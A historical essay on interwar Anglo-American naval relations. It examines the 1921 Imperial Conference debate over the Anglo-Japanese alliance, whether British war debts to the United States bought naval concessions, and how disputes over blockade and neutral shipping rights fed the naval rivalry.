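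William Massey of New Zealand argued for the Japanese alliance from experience. In 1914 he had ten thousand soldiers ready to sail for Europe when he learned that a German squadron was at large in the Pacific. The squadron later sank two British warships, killing 1,600 men. Massey refused to let the troops leave without an escort, and the one that arrived was made up of a British cruiser and a Japanese ship with 12-inch guns. He told the conference that if Japan had been on the other side, neither Australia nor New Zealand could have sent men to the war or food to Britain.

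This was good evidence of how valuable Japan's help had been and how much harm its hostility might do. The evidence that the alliance restrained Japan was weaker. In 1915, while the alliance was in force, Japan had presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, a list of claims to territory and influence. Curzon could point to 1919 and 1920, when he had pressed Japan to join an international group of banks lending to China without reserving whole regions for itself, and Japan had eventually reduced its claim to particular railways. But Capistrano attributes this concession largely to Japan's fear of isolation, after the Americans had threatened to go ahead without Japan.

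Arthur Meighen of Canada opposed renewing the alliance. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Imperial Conference*, a press summary of July 1921, lists three reasons: the conditions that had made the treaty necessary in 1911 were gone, the United States would dislike a renewal, and alliances of this kind went against the spirit of the post-war world. He argued on the last point that if Britain and Japan could have a private league, other countries could form their own, and the League of Nations would lose its purpose. The facts supported his first point. Germany had lost its fleet and Russia was in ruins, and it was hard to name a great power in the Pacific, other than the United States, against which the alliance could still be useful.

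Meighen also told the conference that the alliance gave the Americans both a reason and an excuse to build warships, and that ending it would lead to an agreement on naval limits. An American fleet equal to Britain's would still be much smaller than the British and Japanese fleets together, so parity with Britain could hardly satisfy Congress while Britain and Japan were allies. Some therefore thought Britain should demand a naval treaty in return for ending the alliance, but Meighen thought this unsound. If the conference renewed the alliance anyway, he wanted a clause exempting Canada until its parliament approved.

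The position of Jan Smuts of South Africa is less clear. In his opening speech he said that an arms race against America would be the most fatal mistake, and that the only safe path for the Empire was one it could walk with the Americans. He also opposed all exclusive alliances, including one with the United States. The cable association's summary puts him close to Meighen, though willing to support renewal if someone could assure him that the Empire needed it. The Press Association's *Pacific Treaty*, which reported the debate of 29 June, says he sided with Billy Hughes. The sessions were secret and both reports relied on leaks, but both could be right if Smuts disliked the alliance in principle and was unwilling to break up the Empire's common policy over it.

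The debate over the alliance was the sharpest of the summer. Billy Hughes accused Meighen of practically declaring that Canada would not sign unless America approved. Hughes could not understand why a treaty that suited the Empire should need America's consent, especially when America had invented the League, refused to join it, and was now building the world's largest navy. He offered a clause that would end the alliance as soon as America and Japan disarmed. A few days later, the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *The Imperial Conference* reported a split of five to one for renewal on the general principle.

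Yet Billy Hughes had already conceded much of what Meighen wanted. On the second day he had called war with America "unthinkable", and said that Australia could accept only a treaty that ruled it out. He also wanted the conference to find out exactly what the Americans objected to and address it. Once the alliance's supporters had agreed that it must not offend the United States, its future depended on whether the Americans would accept any version of it. Secretary Hughes in Washington had already told the British informally that he viewed renewal "in any form with disquietude".

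### Harding's invitation

A legal opinion gave the conference more time to decide about the alliance. In early July the *Hokitika Guardian*'s *Imperial Conference* (1921) reported talk of extending the treaty for three months while Britain sought a triple agreement with Japan and the United States. Then the Lord Chancellor, after consulting the government's lawyers, ruled that the letter of July 1920 had not given notice to end the treaty. The Japanese government had taken the same view. The alliance would therefore continue until a year after either country gave notice. The conference no longer had to choose between renewing the alliance and letting it lapse, because it would stay in force if they did nothing.

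Curzon used the time to approach the Americans. Billy Hughes had suggested following up a Senate resolution in favour of naval reductions, and with the conference's support Curzon asked the American ambassador, George Harvey, about the alliance and a possible meeting. Harvey, a newspaperman with no diplomatic experience, assured him that the American government was much less hostile to the alliance than the American press. On 6 July the British ambassador in Washington learned from Secretary Hughes that Harvey had received no instructions on the subject. But by then the idea of a meeting was advancing quickly. Curzon told Harvey that the Empire hoped the United States would call one, and on 11 July President Harding announced that he was inviting the powers to discuss both armaments and the Pacific.

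The Dominion Prime Ministers wanted to discuss the Pacific before the disarmament conference, which they thought more likely to succeed if the powers already understood one another on Pacific questions. They also could not easily come to Washington late in the autumn. London proposed preliminary talks in England, and then offered to send Lloyd George, Curzon and the Dominion leaders across the Atlantic. Harvey had suggested meeting at Bar Harbor, in Maine. Secretary Hughes refused, to the Imperial Conference's "utmost regret", according to the New Zealand General Assembly's record. Australia and New Zealand would have to wait for an American-led conference to learn what would replace the alliance.

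Billy Hughes wanted a guarantee before he went home, and on 27 July Lloyd George confirmed that if negotiations for a three-power arrangement failed, the alliance would stay in force, adjusted to fit the League Covenant and without reference to India, until one side gave a year's notice. According to Fry, everyone agreed by then that the alliance could not go on in its existing form, that no American alliance was available to replace it, and that some declaration by all three countries would be best. They disagreed about what to do if the Americans would not sign one. The conference also adopted the one-power standard as the Empire's minimum, but put off deciding who would pay for it.

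Harding formally invited Britain but not the Dominions. Smuts wanted the Dominions to receive their own invitations. Lloyd George avoided a dispute by including Dominion representatives in a British Empire delegation. Each representative would sign separately, with Balfour signing for South Africa.

### A promise to consult

Balfour drafted most of the alliance's replacement himself, a three-power agreement that he showed to Secretary Hughes on the eve of the conference. Hughes received it politely but promised nothing. The Foreign Office had warned that such a pact, without the alliance's military clauses, would be "merely a declaration of policy" and "somewhat anodyne". This was probably its main attraction for Balfour, because a mild declaration could go before the American Senate, which had rejected much stronger commitments two years earlier.

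The American and Japanese delegates met Balfour at the State Department on 7 December, and six days later Britain, the United States, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty. They agreed to respect one another's rights over their islands in the Pacific. If diplomacy could not settle a dispute between any of them, they would hold a joint conference. If an outside power threatened them, they would communicate "fully and frankly" about what to do. The treaty was to last ten years, and the Anglo-Japanese alliance would end once all four had ratified it.

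The Four-Power Treaty took the words "fully and frankly" from the alliance, whose first article had required Britain and Japan to communicate that way whenever either thought its interests were in danger. The alliance's second article had required each to go to war for the other. The new treaty extended the consultation to two more countries and dropped the duty to fight. It also applied only to islands, whereas the alliance had covered all of eastern Asia and India. A separate agreement signed by nine powers dealt with China.

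Japan, which Australia and New Zealand feared, had therefore gone from being an ally bound to help them to a country that had promised only to consult. Their protection now rested on a plan, which the Imperial Conference had also approved, to keep the main British fleet in European waters and send it east in a crisis to the still unbuilt base at Singapore. But the new treaty gave the United States a formal part in keeping the peace in the Pacific for the first time, and it removed any risk that Britain would have to choose sides in a war between Japan, its ally, and the United States, its largest creditor.

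The Japanese government did not try to force Britain to keep its word. In the summer it had maintained that the alliance was still in force, and had agreed to join the preliminary talks if the Americans invited it. By the autumn Britain and Japan had grown more distant, and the assassination of the Prime Minister, Hara Takashi, in early November made the British less certain about Japanese policy. But Japan had feared isolation during the banking talks, and the same fear gave it a reason to prefer a four-power agreement to an alliance that Britain no longer wanted. Capistrano writes that the Japanese delegates who met Balfour and Secretary Hughes in December, like their hosts, thought the Washington treaties practical and expected them to bring stability.

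### How much did Canada count?

Some historians credit Meighen with the change. Cassidy argues that Canada mediated between Britain and the United States, and that the Washington conference succeeded as a result. This view has some merit. In February 1921, four months before the London meeting, Meighen cabled Lloyd George to propose ending the alliance and calling a conference of Pacific powers, which is roughly what happened. The British also wanted the whole Empire behind a single foreign policy, so one determined Prime Minister could have more influence than the count of five to one suggests.

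But the idea of a three-power agreement was not Canadian. Capistrano traces it to London's search for a way out of its difficulties in 1919 and 1920, and the Foreign Office was recommending it in the same month as Meighen's cable. Billy Hughes, who wanted renewal, proposed a conference with America and Japan on the second day in Downing Street, and another of his suggestions led to Curzon's approach to Harvey. Anyone who credits Canada must also explain why Meighen did not get the decision he asked for. Fry concludes that he and Smuts "had not triumphed", and the guarantee of 27 July supports that conclusion, since Lloyd George promised to keep the alliance going if the Americans would not sign anything else. The guarantee is also evidence against Gamble's view that the conference ruled out renewing the alliance in the face of American opposition.

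Meighen probably did most to change the order of events. British ministers came to the conference wanting to renew the alliance first and bring the Americans in afterwards. His opposition made a quick renewal awkward, and the Lord Chancellor's ruling made it unnecessary, so the alliance was still unrenewed when Harding's invitation arrived. After that, the outcome depended on the Americans. If they had refused Balfour's draft, Britain would have kept its Japanese ally, and Meighen would have had to fall back on his clause exempting Canada.

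## Did Britain's debts to America buy naval concessions?

When Britain signed the naval treaty in February 1922, it owed the United States Treasury more than $4 billion, which the Americans could legally demand at any time. This debt could have bought parity in any of three ways. American officials may have offered easier repayment in exchange for naval limits. The debt may have left Britain too poor to compete, even if no American mentioned it. Or the British Treasury may have used the debt to win its arguments with the Admiralty. There is very little evidence of an explicit trade. The British Treasury certainly used debt against the Admiralty, but the government owed most of that debt to its own citizens.

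### Borrowing to lend

For the first three years of the war, Britain paid for its own forces and much of its allies' effort. By 1917 it "had exhausted its international credit", in the words of Jill Eicher, a former US Treasury official whose book Douglas (2025) reviews in *When Churchill Slammed America*. After the United States entered the war that April, the American government borrowed from its own citizens and used the money to pay American suppliers, in return for promises of repayment from the Allied governments.

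Balfour explained to the House of Lords in March 1923 how Britain came to owe its share of the debt (Hansard, 1923). Britain was buying American goods for its own forces while lending to its allies, and it could afford either but not both. It asked the United States to take over the lending. The Americans declined, so Britain borrowed dollars for its own purchases and used the money this freed to keep lending to its allies.

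Balfour therefore held that America had in effect lent to the other Allies on British security. Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury Secretary, had already denied this in *Statement Issued to the Press by the Secretary of the Treasury* (1922). He wrote that each government had signed only for its own purchases, and that his department had always treated Britain's debt as unrelated to other Allied loans or to German reparations. Balfour was right about why Britain had needed to sign, even though Mellon's account of who had signed for what was also correct.

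Congress wrote the American view into law on 9 February 1922, three days after the powers signed the naval treaty. It created a commission to agree repayment terms with the debtors, but forbade it to charge less than 4¼ per cent interest, extend repayment beyond June 1947, or cancel any of the debt.

Britain answered on 1 August with the Balfour Note, addressed to France and five other countries that owed it money, with a courtesy copy for Washington. The Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Lord Balfour's Note on Inter-Allied Debts* (1922) gives the full text. Germany, Russia and the Allies owed Britain about £3,400 million, while Britain owed the United States about £850 million. Britain offered to forgive all its allies' debts and give up its share of German reparations as part of a general cancellation. Otherwise, it would collect only as much as it had to pay America. The economist John Maynard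 Keynes, in *Essays in Persuasion*, reckoned that Britain was offering to give up, on paper, more than twice what it would gain. The United States, the only large creditor with no debts of its own to be forgiven, did not accept.

### The terms of 1923

Stanley Baldwin, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, went to Washington in January 1923 to negotiate. Bonar Law, by then Prime Minister, thought the terms too harsh, but his Cabinet accepted them. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Refunding Foreign Debts* (1923), the original loans came to $4,075 million and the unpaid interest to $630 million. After deducting two payments Britain had made in the autumn of 1922 and a small final sum in cash, the two governments settled on a debt of $4,600 million.

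| | Limits in the 1922 law | Settlement of 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | at least 4¼ per cent | 3 per cent for ten years, then 3½ per cent |
| Time to repay | about 25 years | 62 years |
| Yearly payment | about $300 million, if spread evenly | $161 million in the first year, $184 million in the eleventh |

Over the 62 years Britain would pay $11.1 billion, including $6.5 billion in interest. The commission had exceeded its powers, so Congress had to amend the law. The commission justified the low early payments by citing unemployment and high taxes in Britain, and the interest rate by citing what financially strong governments normally paid on long loans.

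At the pre-war exchange rate, $161 million was about £33 million. Parliament voted the navy about £58 million in 1923–24, much the same in 1926–27, and about £56 million in 1929–30, so the payment to America equalled nearly three-fifths of the naval budget in each of those years. The eight capital ships the Admiralty had wanted in 1920 would have cost the equivalent of 27 months of payments. Britain paid on schedule. Time reported that it had paid a total of $642.7 million by its eighth half-yearly payment, at the end of 1926.

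### An open trade

The order of events makes it hard to believe that the Americans bought the Washington treaty with debt relief. Balfour accepted Hughes's ratio in November 1921, when no American official had authority to change the terms of the debt. Hughes could still have hinted at leniency, or at a sudden demand for the money. But if he had, Balfour had an excellent opportunity to bring it up nine months later, when he argued in his Note that Britain deserved generous treatment. He appealed to the common cause, the British taxpayer and the state of world trade, but never mentioned the treaty.

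The 1923 debt settlement does not look like a reward for British naval concessions either. President Harding told Congress that the agreement was in effect a pledge against war and war spending, but none of its terms concerned ships. Britain also paid more interest than France and Italy, which settled later. Over the whole life of the agreements, the average rate was about 3.3 per cent for Britain, 1.6 per cent for France and 0.4 per cent for Italy. France got a lower rate than Britain even though it had blocked the limit on smaller warships that Hughes wanted at the Washington conference.

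President Herbert Hoover once offered to reduce Britain's war debt in exchange for territory, not naval concessions. He made the offer in October 1929, when Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour Prime Minister, visited for talks that helped produce the London naval treaty. According to *The Cabinet and the Presidency*, a volume of his memoirs, Hoover suggested that Britain sell Bermuda, Trinidad and British Honduras to the United States for a credit against the debt. He wanted the first two for defence and the third to use in a bargain with Mexico. MacDonald "did not rise to the idea at all", and Hoover suspected that MacDonald did not take repayment very seriously. Louis McFadden, a Republican congressman, told the House of Representatives that MacDonald had offered Bermuda and Hoover had turned it down. McFadden was repeating what he had heard, so Hoover's account is better evidence, although he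 published it more than twenty years after the talks. In both accounts they agreed on no sale, and Britain signed the treaty the following April without one.

American politicians pressed the connection harder in 1932, after the Depression had interrupted the payments. In June, Hoover proposed sweeping arms cuts at the general disarmament conference in Geneva while European governments were meeting at Lausanne to discuss reparations. The timing started rumours, and the State Department's *Index* to its diplomatic papers for that year lists an American denial of any arrangement linking disarmament, war debts and reparations. It also lists talks in London to resolve conflicts between Hoover's plan and a rival one from Baldwin. Britain was openly opposing the American president on naval cuts even though it was about to ask for a revision of its debt.

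That December, Hoover told Congress that arms reduction was relevant to the debts, and suggested that the same officials coordinate the negotiations on debts, trade and disarmament. Papers Past's *War Debts Disarmament And Trade*, a New Zealand newspaper's report of the message, adds that Senator Borah wanted a single world conference on arms, money and debts. By then Hoover had lost the election, and Franklin Roosevelt refused to share responsibility before taking office. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, and Sir Ronald Lindsay, the British ambassador, talked about the debt early in 1933. They discussed who should negotiate and when, and Lindsay worried about offending France, but neither man raised naval limits.

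Both governments probably had good reasons to keep the debts separate from naval negotiations. The Americans insisted that the debt was a contract like any other, and accepting something other than money would have weakened that position. The British wanted cancellation because the war had been a shared effort, and they would have gained little if they had to give up cruisers or islands in return. Britain had in any case conceded parity in every class of warship by 1932.

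### A poorer rival

The debt could have influenced Britain without any such conversation. A government that owes £850 million abroad must earn or buy dollars to repay it, which leaves less to spend on ships. It also has reason to avoid a shipbuilding contest with its creditor. British ministers deciding on battleships in 1921 knew that Britain would have to pay, even if they did not know how much.

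When Britain signed the naval treaty, it had paid no interest on its American loans since the spring of 1919. It made two payments in late 1922, only after the United States had asked for its money. The American loans were about a ninth of Britain's national debt. Most of the interest that strained the budget in 1921 went to British holders of war loans, and Britain would have owed them that interest even if the United States had forgiven every dollar. The Naval Historical Foundation treats payments on the public debt as one of several reasons for naval cuts, including the limits of what taxpayers would bear and the cost of the new Royal Air Force.

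By the late 1920s, German reparations and debt instalments from France and Italy covered most of Britain's yearly payments to Washington, as Balfour's Note had intended. In these years Britain also laid down more warships than its rivals. Britain's overall debt made naval competition less attractive, but it is hard to find a ship that the American part of the debt stopped it from building.

### The Treasury's case

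Debt was much more useful in arguments within the British government. Each year the Admiralty had to defend its spending plans to the Treasury, and ministers settled any disputes the two departments could not resolve. The Treasury had firm views on the size of the fleet well before the Americans proposed a limit. In 1919, according to Navy General Board, Austen Chamberlain pressed to save money by limiting the navy to 15 capital ships, the number the Washington treaty eventually allowed.

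The Geddes committee, a group of businessmen, gave the Treasury outside support. It reported in the winter of 1921–22 that the navy could manage on about £60 million in the coming year, £21 million less than the Admiralty had planned to spend. The Admiralty published a rebuttal, and a Cabinet committee under Churchill then reviewed the figures. The government asked Parliament for about £65 million, so the Treasury got most of what it wanted. Part of the saving came from the Washington treaty, which had removed the need to pay for new battlecruisers.

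Churchill became Chancellor in 1924 and turned against the Admiralty's programme of new cruisers. He also quarrelled with the Americans over war debts, so he could easily have cited the debts as a reason to cut the cruisers. But he based his case on the budget as a whole and on his belief that war with Japan was very unlikely. The Cabinet already assumed that there would be no great war for ten years, and in 1928 he persuaded it to restart the ten years automatically each day. Admirals who wanted money for a war in the 1930s then had to explain why this daily renewal should stop.

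This pressure affected the navy far more than any American demand did, and is the best reason for saying that debt helped bring about parity. But the Treasury was trying to hold down spending and had no particular wish for equality with the United States, which was the American condition for a treaty.

### The end of payments

In June 1931, with the German banking system close to collapse, Hoover proposed that governments suspend payments to one another for a year. Congress approved the plan in December. Debtors were to repay the postponed sums over ten years, starting in July 1933 (Senate Finance Committee, *Foreign Debt Moratorium*, 1931).

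Naval estimates fell to about £50.5 million in 1932–33, the lowest between the wars, even though the moratorium had suspended Britain's debt payments to America. This suggests that the payments had not kept the fleet small, but the evidence is rough because the Depression had cut tax revenue. Spending started to rise the following year because of events in Asia and later in Germany. The Cabinet had dropped the ten-year assumption in March 1932, after Japanese forces attacked Shanghai.

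Britain made one more full payment, of 95 million dollars in gold, in December 1932. Stimson's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation* (1932) records that Lindsay, the British ambassador, brought him a note about it on 10 December. In it, Britain agreed to pay but asked that the whole sum count towards the principal in any final settlement. Britain made two token payments in 1933, and each time Roosevelt said that he personally did not regard it as in default.

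Congress ended this arrangement in April 1934 with the Johnson Act, which barred Americans from lending to governments in default on their debts to the United States. Roosevelt could no longer excuse a token payment. On 5 June Neville Chamberlain, Austen's half-brother and now Chancellor, told the Commons that Britain faced a bill of $262 million that month, including arrears, and would owe more than £70 million over the year (Hansard, 1934). The year's total was well above the naval budget of about £57 million. He said Britain would suspend payment but did not repudiate the debt. The United States replied a week later that Britain could avoid default by paying the June instalment alone, and offered to consider repayment in goods or services (summarised in Papers Past). Britain did not take up the offer, and in December it withheld another $117.6 million.

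The default annoyed Congress but did little damage to naval relations. Less than two years later Britain and the United States signed another naval treaty, and Hall finds that by 1936 their antipathy was fading because both felt threatened by other powers. The Johnson Act did more harm, since it prevented Britain from borrowing in New York to rearm. On 1 June 1940, while British troops were escaping from Dunkirk, the State Department sent the embassy its usual statement of the amounts due. The ambassador acknowledged it on 7 June (State Department, *Text of a Note Dated June 7, 1940 from the British Ambassador*, 1940). That September the United States acquired leases for bases in several British territories, including Bermuda and Trinidad, under an arrangement that gave Britain fifty old American destroyers but left the war debt unpaid.

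## Why did the right to stop neutral ships at sea divide the two navies?

Besides the unpaid debt, the war left Americans with a grievance over Britain's treatment of their shipping. Until the United States entered the war in April 1917, British warships stopped American merchant ships, searched them and sent many into port, where some lost their cargoes. Britain cited its belligerent rights, the rights a state at war claims over neutral shipping. Americans appealed to the freedom of the seas, the doctrine that neutral trade should pass unhindered in wartime. By the end of 1927, the British Foreign Office officials who handled American affairs had come to believe that this dispute lay behind the American demand for parity.

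### A cargo for Rotterdam

Suppose an American steamer left New York in the spring of 1915 with wheat and cotton for Rotterdam. The Netherlands was neutral, and so was the ship. But Rotterdam is near the mouth of the Rhine, and barges could take the goods upriver into Germany.

A British captain who wanted to stop the steamer had two traditional grounds, blockade and contraband. A navy blockading an enemy's coast may capture any ship that tries to get through, whatever its cargo, but this was little help because Rotterdam was not an enemy port. Contraband means goods useful in war that are on their way to an enemy. A warship may seize them anywhere on the open sea, but governments had never agreed on which goods counted. They all included rifles but disagreed about wheat, which feeds civilians as well as soldiers. To treat goods addressed to a Dutch port as bound for the enemy, the captain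 also needed the doctrine of continuous voyage, which counts New York to Rotterdam and Rotterdam to Germany as a single journey.

On 11 March 1915 Britain claimed a broader right than any of these doctrines clearly allowed. In reprisal for Germany's submarine campaign, it ordered the navy to stop all goods going to or from Germany, contraband or not, even if they travelled through neutral ports. A patrol would now send the steamer into a British harbour. The owners could free the cargo by showing that it would stay in the Netherlands, usually by consigning it to a trust of Dutch businessmen who guaranteed that it would. If they failed, a prize court, the British court that judged captures at sea, would decide what happened to the cargo.

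### From Paris to London

Governments had tried to settle such cases in advance with the Declaration of Paris of 1856. Britain and the other European powers agreed that, except for contraband, enemy goods were safe on a neutral ship and neutral goods were safe on an enemy ship. A blockade would bind neutrals only if the blockading force was strong enough to keep ships away from the coast. The powers also abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack trade. The United States had a small navy and might need privateers, so it offered to sign only if the others exempted all private property at sea, except contraband, from capture. They refused. The Declaration did not define contraband or address continuous voyage.

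Each country later took the other's side when that served its interests. In the American Civil War, the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of British cargoes bound for the Bahamas because their owners meant them for the Confederacy. In the Boer War, British cruisers stopped ships carrying American food to Delagoa Bay, a Portuguese harbour with a railway to the Transvaal. Campbell writes in *Trading with the Enemy* that few people thought the British case well founded, because it rested on little more than suspicion that the ships were going to trade with the enemy. Lord Salisbury conceded that food was contraband only if it was going to the enemy's forces.

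Ten naval powers met in London in the winter of 1908–09 to write a fuller code. Their Declaration of London divided goods into three classes: absolute contraband, such as arms; conditional contraband, such as food; and a free list. A navy could seize conditional contraband only on its way to the enemy's forces or government. The declaration applied continuous voyage to absolute contraband but, in almost every case, not to conditional contraband. It also forbade a blockading fleet to close neutral ports. The table shows what this would have meant for goods shipped through Rotterdam to Germany.

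| Goods | Declaration of London | British practice in 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles | Britain could seize them | Britain seized them |
| Wheat | free to pass, because the ship was going to a neutral port | Britain stopped it |
| Raw cotton | free to pass, because it was on the free list | Britain stopped it, and declared it contraband in August |

Christopher Hall suggests that the British delegates conceded so much in the Declaration of London because they expected Britain to be neutral in the next European war. The House of Lords rejected the Declaration in 1911, and Britain never ratified it. When war broke out in 1914, the United States asked both sides to follow it anyway. Britain agreed, but with changes that removed most of the protection for neutrals.

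### American anger and Lloyd George's refusal

In October 1915 the American government called the British measures "ineffective, illegal, and indefensible". It complained that Scandinavian ships could still reach Germany's Baltic ports, so the so-called blockade fell more heavily on some neutrals than on others. Britain replied by citing precedents from the American Civil War. In July 1916 it published a blacklist of more than eighty American firms and individuals with German connections, and barred British subjects from trading with them. President Wilson was furious, and that September he told Colonel House, "Let us build a navy bigger than hers and do what we please." Congress had authorised the sixteen capital ships a few weeks before.

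The quarrel stopped short of a breach partly because Americans were selling far more to the Allies than they had lost in trade with Germany. German submarines also did worse harm than British cruisers because they killed people, whereas the British seized property and then argued their case in court.

After entering the war, the United States helped cut off Germany's supplies without accepting the British view of the law. The U.S. State Department's policy was to restrict American exports, as any country was entitled to do, but not to help blockade neutral countries or take part in measures it had earlier regarded as "unfounded in international law".

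Wilson made freedom of the seas the second of the Fourteen Points, his peace programme of January 1918. Ships were to move freely in peace and war, except where nations jointly closed the seas to enforce international agreements. When the Allies met in Paris that autumn to settle the armistice terms, Lloyd George rejected the point. He told House that if he accepted it, Britain would within a week have a new Prime Minister who would refuse it too. House hinted that America might make a separate peace. On 3 November Lloyd George agreed to discuss the subject at the peace conference in the light of the new conditions of war, but he would not concede the principle.

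Wilson did not press for neutral rights at the Paris peace conference. Anderson explains in *Immunity of Neutral Sea-Borne Commerce* (1930) that Wilson expected the United States to join the League of Nations, whose members could not be neutral in a future war and so would have no neutral rights to defend. This reasoning failed when the Senate rejected the League. Article 16 of the Covenant required League members to cut off a state that went to war in breach of its promises, and to stop nonmembers from trading with it. Britain's navy was the most likely to enforce such a ban, and the United States was the most important nonmember.

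### What the dispute had to do with cruisers

A blockading navy has to watch wide stretches of sea day and night. It needs more ships than it has on patrol at any time, because some are always refuelling or under repair. In 1915 Britain watched the northern approaches to the North Sea with about two dozen armed liners. These were enough because its battle fleet kept Germany's warships at home and no neutral was prepared to fight for its cargoes.

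A neutral with a strong navy could resist searches by escorting its merchant ships in convoy. The Declaration of London, which never took effect, would have exempted such convoys from search. A British officer who met an American convoy would therefore have to let it pass or risk firing on American warships, and a British armed liner would have no chance against a 10,000-ton cruiser. The United States needed cruisers to make its resistance believable, and Britain needed more of them to keep searching neutral ships. Both countries could truthfully say that their cruisers were for protecting trade.

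Austen Chamberlain, Foreign Secretary from 1924 to 1929, complained that British naval officials thought so much about using cruisers to defend food supplies that they overlooked how useful the same ships were for attack (Michael Hall, *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930*, 1990). American naval officers were aware of the cruisers' offensive value.

### The British review of 1928–29

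The Geneva conference broke down over cruisers in August 1927. That month, Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office's American department wrote that naval competition would continue unless the two countries found some means of "eliminating this 'blockade' difficulty" (quoted in *Belligerent versus Neutral Rights, August–December 1927*, 2009). In October he circulated a 25-page analysis of blockade practice to show that a settlement was possible. Chamberlain took the matter to the Cabinet, and a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence began work under Lord Salisbury on 11 January 1928. It met sixteen times and produced two reports, dated 13 February and 6 March 1929 (McKercher, *Belligerent Rights in 1927–1929*, 1986).

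The Foreign Office argued that Britain was now most likely to go to war because of its League commitments, and that its main weapon would be blockade. Americans would not put up with another blockade like the one in 1915, and this time they would have a fleet. Michael Hall reports that House and an American general, both friendly to Britain, warned the embassy that a full blockade could lead to war between the two countries. Craigie thought agreement was still within reach because the United States was about to replace Britain as the leading sea power, and leading sea powers like to keep their right of blockade. He wanted private talks with Washington alone, since a general conference would bring in every other country with an interest in neutral trade.

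Maurice Hankey, secretary to both the Cabinet and the Committee of Imperial Defence, wanted Britain to keep its full rights to stop neutral ships at sea. Britain had no great army to threaten a continental enemy, and many people believed that the blockade had won the First World War. He thought that bargaining away the power to search neutral ships would severely weaken the country. In December 1927 he was saying privately that he would resign if the government bargained it away.

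Craigie's forecast about American interests also helped Hankey's case. If the Americans were going to value blockade more as their navy grew, Britain could wait for them to change their minds instead of making concessions for an agreement now. But a legal right was worth only as much as Britain could enforce. Hankey could preserve all of Britain's claims and still find, in the next war, that the Cabinet dared not enforce them against American ships. Any new rules would have the same weakness, because an American government with an equal fleet might insist on interpreting them its own way.

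The Cabinet spent all of 7 December 1928 discussing American policy. Chamberlain said that belligerent rights were the root of the other disputes. Churchill, Salisbury and William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, opposed concessions. Salisbury's sub-committee favoured a "high" view of British rights and opposed an international conference, and the Cabinet agreed.

By February 1929 Chamberlain had given up hope of agreeing on the rules and instead proposed an arbitration treaty with the United States that would cover disputes over belligerent rights, which every earlier British government had kept out of such treaties. Britain would then ask Washington to drop any idea of a conference, unless the conference would only codify existing practice as the US Navy's own manual described it. His party lost the election in May before he could carry out the plan.

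### Borah's conference and Hoover's food ships

In February 1928 Senator Borah, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called for a conference to codify the law of the sea. Craigie went to Washington that April to discourage the idea and found that the State Department did not want a conference either. Officials there were busy with the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the treaty of August 1928 whose signatories renounced war as an instrument of policy. In February 1929, however, Congress included a request for a treaty on neutral and belligerent rights in the act that authorised fifteen new cruisers.

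Borah's British sympathisers included Joseph Kenworthy, a Labour MP and former naval officer, and George Young, a former diplomat. Their book *Freedom of the Seas* warned that the two peoples had already fought one war over these principles and might fight another. They wanted Britain to give up naval blockade, which they thought submarines and aircraft had made obsolete, and to police the seas jointly with the Americans.

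President Hoover, who disliked Borah's conference as much as the British did, had a narrower plan, which was to let food ships through a blockade. In October 1929 he suggested to Ramsay MacDonald that agreeing on this might spare them from going further into neutral rights, and the two men drafted a passage for their joint statement. The Cabinet was alarmed and told MacDonald that the chiefs of staff opposed even a partial surrender. He had the passage removed, but on his return told ministers that they had made a mistake. His colleague Lord Parmoor asked for a new inquiry in which officers would advise but have no say in the report. The Labour government kept the blockade policy it had inherited from the Conservatives.

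Hoover published the idea himself on 11 November. In his *Armistice Day Address* (1929), he proposed treating ships carrying only food like hospital ships, which warships must leave alone. He pointed out that the relief of occupied Belgium, which he had run, had brought in more than 2,000 shiploads of food through two rings of blockade. He thought fear for food supplies was one of the main reasons countries built navies, and that removing this fear would make navies easier to reduce. But he offered the idea only for discussion, and promised not to raise it at the naval conference due to open in London in January.

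Britain depended on imported food and so seemed to have the most to gain. The Spectator (1929) asked why any sensible person should object. The Evening Post's *Mixed Reception* (1929) reported a general impression that Hoover was offering Britain safe food routes to make it more willing to disarm, though some senators were displeased that the London conference would not discuss freedom of the seas.

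The practical objections were serious. The Daily Telegraph, quoted in *An Armed Peace*, noted that munitions makers used fats and that grain could be turned into industrial alcohol. It added that the rule would be uneven, because it would protect a country fed by sea but not an enemy that could be starved by land. Anderson doubted that Belgium was a useful precedent. The people fed there lived under enemy occupation, whereas a modern state at war requisitioned everything, and food for its civilians released other food for its army. Britain would also have had to trust an enemy not to sink its grain ships with submarines, even when doing so might win the war. *Food-Ships' Immunity* (1929), in the Sun (Auckland), reported that Arthur Henderson, the Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that the government would examine the idea. Hoover repeated the proposal a year later, adding that neutrals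 should run the ships, but it led to no agreement.

### Had neutrality ended?

Some people in Britain hoped the problem would disappear without a bargain. The Spectator argued in October 1929 that under the League Covenant and the Kellogg–Briand Pact anyone who started a war would be a lawbreaker, and no decent nation would want to trade with a criminal. The government used a similar argument that year when it accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the international court at The Hague. In a White Paper, it reassured the public that the court could not hamper the navy in wartime, because countries bound by both the Covenant and the Pact could not be neutral. The American government replied that this argument did not apply to the United States, since the Pact contained no promise of joint action against an aggressor.

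Anderson's argument implied that the United States could have a navy equal to Britain's and still be unable to protect its trade. If the League ordered a blockade and British cruisers stopped American ships, the United States could not use its fleet to free them, because it had promised in the Pact to settle its disputes by peaceful means. It would have to seek arbitration, but Britain held that its own prize courts must decide first. The case would probably end after the war, by which time the blockade would have achieved its purpose. However, an American president facing angry exporters probably would not have felt so tightly bound by the Pact.

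### Was blockade the root of the rivalry?

There is good evidence that the dispute over neutral ships strengthened the American wish for a large navy. Wilson himself made the connection in 1916. In the spring of 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, who had been a delegate at Geneva, told a British admiral that Americans feared a clash over neutral trade when one of the two countries was at war with a third. The most thorough case that blockade was the root of the naval quarrel, however, came from the British Foreign Office, and when Craigie went to Washington in 1928 expecting American officials to be worried about blockade, he found them thinking about something else. Michael Hall concludes that, for the American government, good naval relations depended on the size of the two fleets and the principle of parity.

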